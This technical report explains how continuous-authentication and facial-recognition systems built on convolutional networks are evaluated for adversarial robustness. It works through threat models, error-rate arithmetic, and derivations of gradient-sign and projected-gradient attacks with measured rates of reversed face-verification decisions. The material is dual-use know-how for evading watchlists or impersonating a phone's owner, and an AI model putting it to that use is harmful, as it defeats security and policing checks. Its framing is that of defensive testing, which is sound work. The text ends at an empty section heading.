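# Testing and verifying the adversarial robustness of continuous authentication and video surveillance built on convolutional networks

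## How authentication and surveillance systems use convolutional networks

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes small filters over a grid of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a motion sensor, and computes a decision from the results. Engineers have used such networks to build both continuous authentication and video surveillance systems. Continuous authentication checks repeatedly during a session that the person using a phone or computer is still the enrolled user. A password or fingerprint checks this only at login, so anyone who picks up the unlocked device afterwards can use it freely. Video surveillance systems find and follow people in camera footage, and sometimes compare their faces with a list of wanted persons.

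Some people have a motive to fool authentication or surveillance systems, and small deliberate changes to an input can reverse a network's decision. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep making the right decision despite such changes. Assessors measure it by attacking the system, and in limited cases they can prove it mathematically.

### From an input to an embedding

In a convolution, the network lays a filter (a short list or small grid of weights) over part of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the filter one step along and repeats. For example, applying the filter −1, 0, 1 to the signal 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 gives 0, 7, 7, 0, which is large where the signal jumps and zero where it is flat. On an image, the same filter picks out edges. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the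 network's answers improve. Each further layer filters the output of the layer before it, usually after a simple step such as setting negative values to zero, so later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

Pooling shrinks the output by replacing each block of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Taking the larger of each pair turns 0, 7, 7, 0 into 7, 7. The network loses some detail about where the jump occurred and has fewer numbers to process.

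The network's final output is an embedding, a vector of numbers used to compare samples. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises people by their typing rhythm. Its login network has four convolutional blocks, whose filters each cover three positions, spaced 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps apart in successive blocks. Each output of the last block therefore depends on 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 input positions. Average pooling then reduces the result to a vector of 64 numbers, which is scaled to length one. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart.

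A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.96.

### Thresholds and errors

The system accepts a sample as a match if its score is above the decision threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

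For the part of their system that monitors typing after login, Dibya and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of impostor attempts got through. On a test set with equal numbers of genuine and impostor attempts, their published rates work out to these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempts | 32,439 | 6,396 | 38,835 |
| Impostor attempts | 1,942 | 36,893 | 38,835 |

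The false acceptance rate is 1,942 / 38,835, or 5.0%, and the false rejection rate is 6,396 / 38,835, or 16.5%. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate, here 10.05%, is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system in one number, but the system doesn't have to run at that threshold.

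It also does not show how much the results depend on the ratio of impostor to genuine attempts. The full test data held 74 impostor attempts for every genuine one. At the same threshold and error rates, that ratio produces 143,690 false acceptances, and only 18% of accepted attempts come from the right person. In ordinary use, nearly every check a phone makes is of its owner, so one false rejection in six checks would make the phone unbearable to use unless the software waited for several bad scores before locking.

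### CNNAuth, a system from 2018

*CNNAuth*, published by Hu, Li and colleagues in 2018, describes an early and fairly typical design for phones. It uses the accelerometer, which measures how the phone moves, and the gyroscope, which measures how it turns. Each sensor has three axes, so each combined reading consists of six numbers, and the phone takes 100 readings a second.

The software cuts the signal into two-second windows and represents each one both as the raw signal over time and as its Fourier transform, which describes the same movement as a mixture of frequencies, each with a strength and a phase. Each form passes through its own stream of convolutional layers before a third set of layers combines them. Hu and colleagues trained this network to identify which of 100 users had produced a window, and it reached 87.14% accuracy. The frequency stream alone reached 86.05% and the raw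 stream alone 83.18%, so using both helped slightly.

Naming one of 100 known people is of no direct use on a phone, so after training, Hu and colleagues froze the network and used it only to extract features. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduced these features to 25 numbers. A one-class support vector machine then learned a boundary around the owner's samples. It needs no examples of impostors, which suits a phone that has data only from its owner. If a new window falls outside the boundary, the phone requires the user to log in again.

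The mean equal error rate was 2.3%, and individual users' rates ranged from 0% to 6.1%. A decision takes two seconds of data plus about 0.17 seconds of computing; the paper reports the total as approximately 3 seconds.

The system would probably perform worse in real use than the 2.3% suggests. The network was apparently trained on the same 100 people who then served as owners and impostors, whereas it would not have been trained on a real thief's data. Hu and colleagues also divided each owner's windows at random between training and testing, so a test window could come from the same minute as a training window. A typing experiment by Dibya and colleagues shows how much such overlap can matter. Accuracy was 95.03% when training included data from the test session, but 86.41% when the network was trained on one session and tested on the next. The impostors in CNNAuth were also volunteers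 doing their own reading, writing and map searches, and none of them was trying to pass as the owner.

### Authentication in 2025 and 2026

Dibya and colleagues studied 133 people who typed the same password over 110 days and found statistically significant changes in timing for two thirds of them. A fixed model will reject such users more and more often, while a model that retrains freely may lose the features that made them recognisable, or may come to accept an impostor who shifts it a little at a time.

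Their answer is to freeze the convolutional network after training and let only a small add-on of 512 weights adapt. The software keeps ten versions of the add-on and favours those with the highest value of

separation − λ × distance from an anchor,

where separation is how much farther impostors lie from the owner than the owner's own samples do. The anchor is a reference version of the add-on, and the weight λ sets the price of moving away from it. That penalty is there to restrain slow mimicry. Adaptation cut the equal error rate from 8.09% to 3.77%.

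That figure warrants caution. The most important of the 231 input features was the day of the week, which is the same for the owner and an impostor at the same keyboard. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In one, the system accepts 96.87% of genuine attempts at a false acceptance rate of 5%, but in another it accepts 88.26% at practically the same rate. More importantly, the system adapts to drift only at the login stage. The continuous stage, which analyses free typing with a combination of four embedding networks, lacks this adaptation and has an equal error rate of 10.05%.

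Other recent designs replace convolution with the transformer, a network that weighs every part of its input against every other part instead of sliding a local filter across it. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues, 2026) applies BERT, a transformer first made for text, to the system logs of an Android phone. Three copies learn the phone's usual network addresses, its battery patterns and the Wi-Fi stations around it. False alarms stayed below 1%, but the data came from one phone over one week, and the researchers injected or provoked the anomalies that served as abnormal cases. The result is therefore closer to a demonstration than to an error rate for telling people apart.

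Transformers are not always more accurate than convolutional networks. Dibya and colleagues compared the two directly on the password data, and the transformer had an error rate of 4.24%, against 3.77% for the convolutional network. All three systems are research prototypes, and their error rates cannot be used to rank them because each has its own data and its own kind of impostor.

### From a camera to a watchlist

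A full surveillance pipeline has four stages. First, a person detection network examines each video frame and returns boxes around people, each with a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames into one path per person, and a wrong link can assign one person's identity to another. Re-identification links the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap by comparing embeddings of the whole body, including build and clothing. Finally, face comparison computes an embedding of each detected face and compares it with those on a watchlist. Errors in early stages affect later ones, because a person whom the detector misses never reaches the later stages.

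Not every system has all four. Live facial recognition, as British police use it, searches a video feed for faces and compares them with a watchlist, without needing to re-identify people by their clothing.

The best public account of that last stage in practice is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It uses video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 volunteers mixed with the crowd and passed the cameras about 4,000 times in total. The laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, used the software to compare faces in the video with a list of roughly 180,000 custody photographs. It added the volunteers' own photographs to the list to measure recognition and left them out to measure false alerts.

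| Threshold | Passes correctly recognised | False alerts with 180,000 photographs | Expected false alert rate with 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic. If a single comparison has a small probability *p* of producing a false match, a search through *N* photographs has a probability of about *Np*, so a list one tenth as long gives about one tenth of the false alerts. A false alert rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the length of the watchlist is also given.

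At threshold 55, which some police deployments have used, the software missed about one pass in nine, even though the participants were cooperative and had been told to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. Recognition also varied with conditions on the day, from 84% on one Oxford Street date to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. At the very lenient threshold of 40, with the full list of 180,000, false alerts occurred on 10.24% of Black women's passes and 0.24% of white women's. At 55 there were only seven false alerts, from three people, which was too few to establish any difference between groups.

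The software groups the consecutive frames in which a person is visible into one "appearance" and logs only the highest score in the group. A single frame above the threshold is therefore enough to produce a match, even a false one, so a wanted person must stay below it in every frame to avoid recognition.

### Where the police use it, and what is inside

Britain is among Europe's leading adopters of live facial recognition, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), and London's Metropolitan Police use it most visibly. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists several deployments in most weeks up to mid-October, all with a minimum threshold of 0.64 and with watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 images. At Oxford Circus on 23 July the cameras saw an estimated 50,465 faces in just over six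 hours. They produced 12 alerts, of which officers confirmed 11 as correct and left one unconfirmed. (The 0.64 belongs to a different product's scale and cannot be set beside Corsight's 55.)

Outside London, Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, a figure Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* cites from the Guardian.

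The Metropolitan Police has also begun to move from vans to fixed cameras. In a pilot in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026, officers mounted cameras on existing street furniture and ran 24 operations. *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, from June 2026, reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. The force also promises static cameras across the West End and Soho by December.

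By August, Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such surveillance, had reported in *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026) that London's mayor wanted permanent cameras on the street. In October, Crow's Nest's news digest *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) carried press reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers there in December 2026. "Permanent" may be too strong, because the Metropolitan Police said in June that the West End cameras would "not be permanent in any one location", and in Croydon the cameras ran only while officers were present.

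False alerts in these operations are rare. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 in a year among more than three million faces, with trained officers reviewing every alert before anyone acts on it. False alerts may still disproportionately affect Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten false alerts in the force's 2025 report involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, though the force called the sample very small.

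Such figures leave out missed matches, however, because a wanted person whom the software fails to recognise sets off no alert. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). These counts would be the same whether nobody on the watchlist came by or the system missed somebody who did, so they could not reveal a successful evasion.

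It is also hard to tell what kind of network some of these systems contain. Published designs show that CNNAuth and the password stage of the typing system are convolutional and that the Android log system is a transformer. Among openly published person detectors, the early YOLO networks are convolutional, while DETR, from 2020, feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* identifies the London police software as NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC, but the force's deployment record and its June announcement do not describe the network. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated Corsight's police product entirely through the product's scores and did not describe its network either. An outside assessor should not assume that either product is convolutional, or that an attack on a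 published network would work on it.

### Adversarial examples and the two meanings of "verification"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the network decide wrongly. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows, and it is meaningful only if the test specifies how to measure the change. A common measure is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, a pixel of 120 may take any value from 118 to 122, and every other pixel may also change by up to 2 at the same time.

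A simplified face matcher shows why such a small budget can be enough. Suppose it takes a grey image of 112 × 112 pixels (12,544 in all), with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 2 becomes 2/255, or about 0.0078. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. A photograph of the right person scores 0.70, above the threshold of 0.64. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by the full 0.0078. Each change lowers the score, for a total drop of 12,544 × 0.001 × 0.0078, or about 0.098. The score is now about 0.60, so the matcher rejects the right person.

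Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.001, so good accuracy on ordinary noisy images is poor evidence of robustness. Over small distances, real networks often behave enough like a weighted sum for attack algorithms to find a damaging direction.

"Verification" has two meanings in this field. Identity verification means deciding whether two samples, such as two face images, come from the same person. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set. A face matcher can make very few errors in identity verification even if none of its properties have been formally verified.

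For the simplified matcher, no change within the budget can lower the score by more than 0.098, so any photograph that starts above 0.738 is guaranteed to stay above the threshold under such an attack. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of many others, so finding the worst case, or even a useful limit on it, is far harder.

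## Stating what the system must withstand

The guarantee for the simplified face matcher covers changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel. It does not cover a wanted man in printed spectacles, or a thief who feeds a phone a recording of its owner's movements. Calling a system "robust" therefore means little until someone states what it should withstand, precisely enough that a test could show it failing. For a phone, such a requirement might read:

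> An intruder has the authentication software and an hour of the owner's recorded movements, can handle the phone but cannot alter its sensor data, and gets 20 attempts. The phone must lock within 30 seconds in at least 95% of attempts. It must lock out its owner less than once in 24 hours of use.

The numbers are only an example, but a real requirement needs numbers in the same places.

### The attacker

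A threat model states the goals, knowledge and capabilities an attacker is assumed to have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. An attacker with no limits, for example, could rewrite the network's weights.

Success rates from different threat models are not comparable either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, contrasts a targeted backdoor, which an attacker plants during training and triggers later, with a patch that only degrades performance. A 60% success rate would mean a different risk in each case.

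*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the usual notation for an attacker's goals. If C(x) is the network's answer for input x and y is the correct answer, an untargeted attack needs an altered input x′ with C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack needs C(x′) = y*, where y* is the attacker's chosen answer. Impersonating a phone's owner is targeted. Evading a watchlist is slightly harder than an untargeted attack, because a wanted person whom the software mistakes for another wanted person still sets off an alert.

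In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, while in a black-box attack they have only its outputs or a substitute network. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds grey-box attacks in between, where the attacker knows, say, the network's architecture but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once someone learns how it works. A system that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but not the other way round. Outsiders can test the police products only as black boxes, and passing such a test would be little evidence that a product could withstand an attacker who had obtained the software.

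A defender may still rely on secrets that are easy to replace and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system, such as a random choice made afresh at each check. A person's face or way of walking does not qualify because it cannot be replaced.

Knowledge of the victim matters just as much in authentication. Most studies assume a zero-effort attacker, which is the term Eberz (2018) uses in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* for another volunteer who behaves normally. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* (2022) went further and had 20 volunteers watch the owner before imitating them. This tests human mimicry but does not show how the network would respond to a signal computed to fool it.

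Researchers' choice of training data can also make zero-effort attackers seem easier to catch than they are. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, the 2017 conference paper behind Eberz's chapter on metrics, found that including the impostors' own data in the training set caused error rates to be underestimated by 63%. Drawing training samples at random from the whole recording, as Hu and colleagues did for CNNAuth, led to an underestimate of 81%.

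The number of tries includes both the queries used to prepare an attack and the attempts an intruder then makes with it. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At one decision every three seconds, 1,000 queries would take 50 minutes on the victim's phone, which would probably lock long before then. An attacker can avoid that lock by preparing the attack on another phone that runs the same software. Once the attack is ready, each attempt on a phone that only just meets the 95% requirement has a 5% chance of success. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

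Finally, the attack has to enter somewhere:

- **The physical scene.** Someone walking past a police camera controls their own clothes and face and little else.
- **The sensor data stream.** An attacker who has taken over a phone or a camera's network connection can change the numbers directly.
- **The training data.** The attacker plants samples from which the network learns the wrong thing. In a system that keeps adapting to its user, like the login stage of Dibya and colleagues' typing system, this route stays open after deployment.

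Attackers can also target stored templates, the embeddings recorded at enrolment. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) presents a system that recognises people by the sound of their blowing on a phone. It lists template theft as a threat, alongside mimicry, replayed recordings and synthetic signals.

A threat model should include crude attacks too. According to NIST, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020.

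### Why a digital attack may fail at the sensor

Many experiments alter the stored numbers just before they enter the network. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this a feature-space attack, as opposed to a problem-space attack, which changes the real object the numbers represent. The distinction matters because many sets of numbers correspond to no real object.

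If an attack changes CNNAuth's raw and Fourier inputs separately, the two will usually contradict each other, and no movement of the phone could produce both. The accelerometer and gyroscope readings must also be consistent with each other, because turning the phone changes the direction in which the accelerometer registers gravity.

An attacker on camera cannot change the background, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. Blur, distance and video compression can also erase a difference of two brightness levels before the image reaches the network.

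*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), on systems that sense people through disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, found that attacks succeeded less often when they were constrained to match the regularities of real radio signals. It concluded that unconstrained digital attacks may overstate the practical danger. Even the constrained attacks only approximated real ones, because the researchers computed them on data and did not optimise a signal for transmission over the air.

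Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small digital changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but think that a network vulnerable to small digital changes is "almost certainly" vulnerable to realistic attacks too. A network that fails digitally probably has some physical weakness, but the success rate of digital attacks is a poor estimate of how often a physical attack would work. To measure that, an assessor has to test through the sensor.

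If the attacker can write to the data stream, most of these obstacles disappear. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) models such an attacker for devices that count pedestrians. The false readings are

ỹ(t) = y(t) + a(t),

where y(t) is the true set of readings at time t and a(t) may be non-zero for at most κ sensors. Each false reading must also be a whole number no larger than the device can report. One permitted attack simply replays earlier readings.

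To withstand replay, an authentication system needs separate evidence that the data are fresh. Making the network more robust does not help, because a recording of the owner is a genuine sample that a good matcher ought to accept.

### Why the attack must adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how that defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that anyone who proposes a defence must also attempt an adaptive attack on it.

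Standard attacks can fail even when a system is vulnerable. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the network's output would change if each input value changed slightly. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. The standard attack then fails and the system looks robust, but an attacker who knows about the defence can recover the missing information from the network's outputs or by optimising a different quantity.

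Developers who try to test their defences with adaptive attacks can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

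That now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, the best combination of AI agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of defences written as homework-style exercises, all without human help. Those agents used models from mid-2025, so current ones could probably break more than 37% of the real-world defences.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each image. Suppose two attacks each reverse 40 of 100 correct decisions, with 10 in common. Reporting the better attack gives a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image gets 70%. If the developers change the defence after the test, they need a new adaptive attack.

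### The properties as formulas

Let f(x) be the embedding of a sample x, t the enrolled template, s the similarity between two embeddings and τ the decision threshold. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far the attacker has changed the sample. For an impostor's sample x, the requirement is

s(f(x′), t) < τ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

For a genuine user's sample x, it is

s(f(x′), t) > τ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

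On a phone, the impostor condition keeps intruders out, and the genuine-user condition stops an attacker from making the phone reject its owner. On a watchlist, the genuine-user condition prevents evasion, and the impostor condition must hold for every photograph on the list.

The simplified matcher has a threshold of 0.64, and altering a photograph can shift its score by at most 0.098. An impostor's photograph that starts at 0.50 can reach at most 0.598, so the property holds. One that starts at 0.55 may reach 0.648, so the matcher is not robust for that photograph, even though it correctly rejects the unaltered image.

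The conditions change slightly for video when the system decides by the frame with the highest match score, as Corsight's software does. Under any attack within the budget, at least one frame must stay above the threshold to prevent evasion, and every frame must stay below it to prevent impersonation.

For person detection, let b be the true box around a person. For every x′ within the budget, the detector must still return a box b′ whose confidence is above the detection threshold and for which

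IoU(b′, b) ≥ 0.5.

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If b is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and b′ is the same size but 30 pixels to the right, they share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, so the IoU is 0.54 and the detection counts. A shift of 40 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.43, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the detection does not count. That threshold is a convention, and an assessor should choose one that leaves enough of the person in the box for the next stage. In a crowd, each box should also count for only one person, because otherwise a neighbour's box could hide a missed detection.

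These conditions concern one sample at a time. For a whole system, Carlini and colleagues use

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ],

where f is now the whole classifier, L measures how wrong its answer is, the maximum is over every x′ within the budget and E is the average over samples. If L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the result is the error rate under the best possible attack. An actual attack may miss the worst x′, so it can only show that the rate is at least a certain size. A proof can show that it is at most a certain size.

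### Choosing the budget

The formulas leave open which changes count as "within the budget", and each common choice omits something a real attacker could do.

| Budget | What the attacker may do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels | Change every pixel by up to ε | Glasses, printed clothing and anything else plainly visible |
| Patch | Put anything inside one region of a stated size | Changes outside the region, however faint |
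| Rotation and lighting | Turn the image or scale its brightness within stated ranges | Designed patterns, local shadows, a head turned away from the camera |
| Limits on sensor signals | Alter a stated number of sensors within their working range | Whether a person could produce the movement, unless the limits also cover this |

No budget in the table contains all the others. Sunlight might brighten an image by 10%, which takes a pixel from 200 to 220, ten times the change that a budget of 2 allows. A faint pattern over the whole image may fit the budget of 2 but fall outside both the patch budget and the lighting budget.

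Small changes to all pixels are popular mainly because they are easy to define and analyze mathematically. They suit an attacker who can edit the image file. For someone walking past a camera, a patch on the clothing combined with changes of angle and light is closer to the real threat, but the set of possible inputs is harder to describe and search. Testers should set the budget of allowed changes according to where the attacker can interfere, and should not treat a result for one budget as a result for another.

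### From one decision to a whole session

A continuous authentication system makes many decisions, so the success rate for a single window of data does not show how long an intruder can use the phone. In a hypothetical example, a phone makes a decision every three seconds and locks after two rejections in a row. The example uses Hu and colleagues' mean equal error rate of 2.3% as both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, although they measured it on two-second windows and their system asks for a new login after a single rejection.

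Suppose the phone rejects each window independently with probability q. Let E be the expected number of windows until it locks, and F the expected number still to come after one rejection. Then

E = 1 + qF + (1 − q)E and F = 1 + (1 − q)E,

which gives E = (1 + q)/q².

The phone rejects each of an ordinary intruder's windows with probability q = 0.977, so the intruder lasts about 2.1 windows, or 6 seconds. If an attack raises acceptance to 80%, q falls to 0.2 and the intruder lasts 30 windows, or 90 seconds. For owners, q averages 0.023, which means a lockout about every 97 minutes. At 6.1%, the highest rate for any owner in the study, a lockout comes every 14 minutes.

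The same method works for other lockout rules:

| Rejections in a row | Ordinary intruder lasts | Intruder with 80% acceptance lasts | Owner's time between lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 6 seconds | 90 seconds | 97 minutes |
| 3 | 9 seconds | 8 minutes | 70 hours |

Only the rule requiring three rejections in a row meets the example requirement for the owner, but it gives the attacker eight minutes. To lock out 95% of intruders within 30 seconds under that rule, the system would have to accept no more than about 20% of windows under attack, a limit an assessor can test directly.

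The right rule depends on the application, as *GANTouch* (2022), a study of authentication by touchscreen gestures, notes. The time limit also depends on the application. *Hacking in the Blind* (2016) describes attacks on safety-critical terminals that take well under a second, while one continuous authentication system needed to observe an impostor for 12 seconds. Shorter windows speed up the response but make accuracy less stable. In *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020), average response times ranged from 0.49 to 2.35 seconds and were longer with wider windows.

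All these session figures assume that windows are independent, which is doubtful because successive windows come from the same person doing much the same thing. Suppose instead that the attack works either in every window of a session or in none. The average acceptance rate is still 80%, but 80% of intruders are never locked out and the phone catches the rest in six seconds. Under independence, only about 3% of intruders would last longer than five minutes.

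Owners suffer from clustering too. If the owner's false rejection rate stays at 2.3% but each rejection raises the next window's chance of rejection to 50%, the phone locks them out about every nine minutes instead of every 97.

Eberz makes the same point about ordinary impostors. A false acceptance rate of 10% could mean that the system eventually catches every attacker, or that one attacker in ten always gets through. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* found errors of the second, systematic kind to be very common across 16 datasets, especially with eye movements and less so with touchscreen input. Some distinctive features lowered the average error rate while making systematic errors more common. *SoK* (2025), a security review of biometrics based on Wi-Fi signals, also found that some models with excellent average performance concentrated their errors on a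 few users.

Session tests should report the share of impostors whom the system never locks out, as well as the average time to lockout. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) proposes another useful measure, the longest time an impostor goes undetected. In its example of two ten-minute sessions, that time is one minute in one session and four minutes in the other.

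## Testing face verification

Phone face unlock and watchlist search both compare two faces and check the similarity score against a threshold, so an attack has to push the score across that threshold. In a University of Turku master's thesis, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) measured how easily this can be done in a system built from freely available parts. The study is small and its attack is fairly weak, but it follows the steps any assessor would need.

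### Setting up the test

A detector called MTCNN finds the face, aligns it and crops it to 160 × 160 pixels. InceptionResnetV1, a convolutional network pretrained on the VGGFace2 collection of celebrity photographs, turns the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. The system accepts two images as the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches the threshold.

Mahmoudifar took 169,396 images of 500 people from VGGFace2 and split the people into separate groups of 349 for training, 75 for validation and 76 for testing. The training group went unused because the network needed no further training. Mahmoudifar set the threshold at 0.227, where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common in the validation group, and kept it for the whole study. Choosing the threshold on the test group would have fitted it to those people and made the system look better than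 it was.

Separating the groups keeps the test people from influencing the threshold, but the network had been trained on VGGFace2 before the study began. If that training included any of the 76 test people, the clean results would be too good. It probably did not, because the 500 people and 169,396 images match the part of VGGFace2 that its creators reserved for testing.

On 3,789 unaltered test pairs, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.971, meaning that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor pair 97.1% of the time. At the threshold of 0.227, the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 8.3%. Mahmoudifar then selected 400 pairs that the system had judged correctly, half genuine and half impostor, so that any later mistake would result from the attack.

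### Deriving the attacks from the score

Let x be the crop that the attacker may change, a its embedding, b the embedding of the other image, and s the cosine similarity of a and b. For a small change δ to the pixels,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …,

where gᵢ, the gradient at pixel i, is the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. Software finds all these rates in one backward pass through the network. It starts from the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding,

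(b/|b| − s·a/|a|) / |a|,

and uses the chain rule to carry this back, layer by layer, to the pixels.

The budget allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method. Adding the change to each pixel raises the score of an impostor pair, and subtracting it lowers the score of a genuine pair. If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the changes for an impostor pair are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the score rises by about 0.008. The attack on the simplified face matcher used the same calculation, with every gradient equal to +0.001 or −0.001.

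In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single long step can end up in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent takes several short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α·sign(g(xₜ))].

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. For a genuine pair, the plus sign again becomes a minus.

Mahmoudifar used seven steps of ε/7, which add up to exactly ε, so the projection had nothing to correct. A pixel could use its whole budget only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. A pixel that moved the wrong way once ended at 5/7 of the budget, with no steps left to recover. Testers usually allow longer steps or more of them. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes a version that also starts from a random point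 within the budget and repeats the search several times. A stronger version would probably have reversed more decisions.

### What the attacks did

The network takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.010 is about 1.3 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image. Mahmoudifar changed only one image of each pair. The table gives the share of decisions that each attack reversed.

| ε | Grey levels | Fast gradient sign: genuine | Fast gradient sign: impostor | Projected gradient: genuine | Projected gradient: impostor |
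|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.006 | 0.8 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.008 | 1.0 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.010 | 1.3 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

With 200 pairs of each kind, the last two figures have margins of error of roughly seven and five percentage points. They also leave out the pairs that the system got wrong before the attack. With those pairs included, the rates under attack are about 54% for false rejection and about 84% for false acceptance.

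An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file would do a little worse, because such files store only whole grey levels. Saving the file would erase the change at the smallest budget, a quarter of a level, and reduce the change at the largest from 1.3 levels to 1. The row for 0.008 is therefore probably the better guide for that attacker, and the system still does badly there.

Impostor decisions were easier to reverse mainly because the threshold, 0.227, was closer to the average impostor score than to the average genuine score. Among the 400 pairs, genuine pairs scored 0.607 on average and impostor pairs −0.009. An average impostor pair therefore had to rise by 0.236 to cross the threshold, while an average genuine pair had to fall by 0.380. At a threshold of 0.5, the impostor pair would have to rise by 0.509 and the genuine pair would have to fall by 0.107, so an attacker would probably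 find it easier to make the system reject the right person than accept the wrong one.

### Stricter thresholds and repeated attempts

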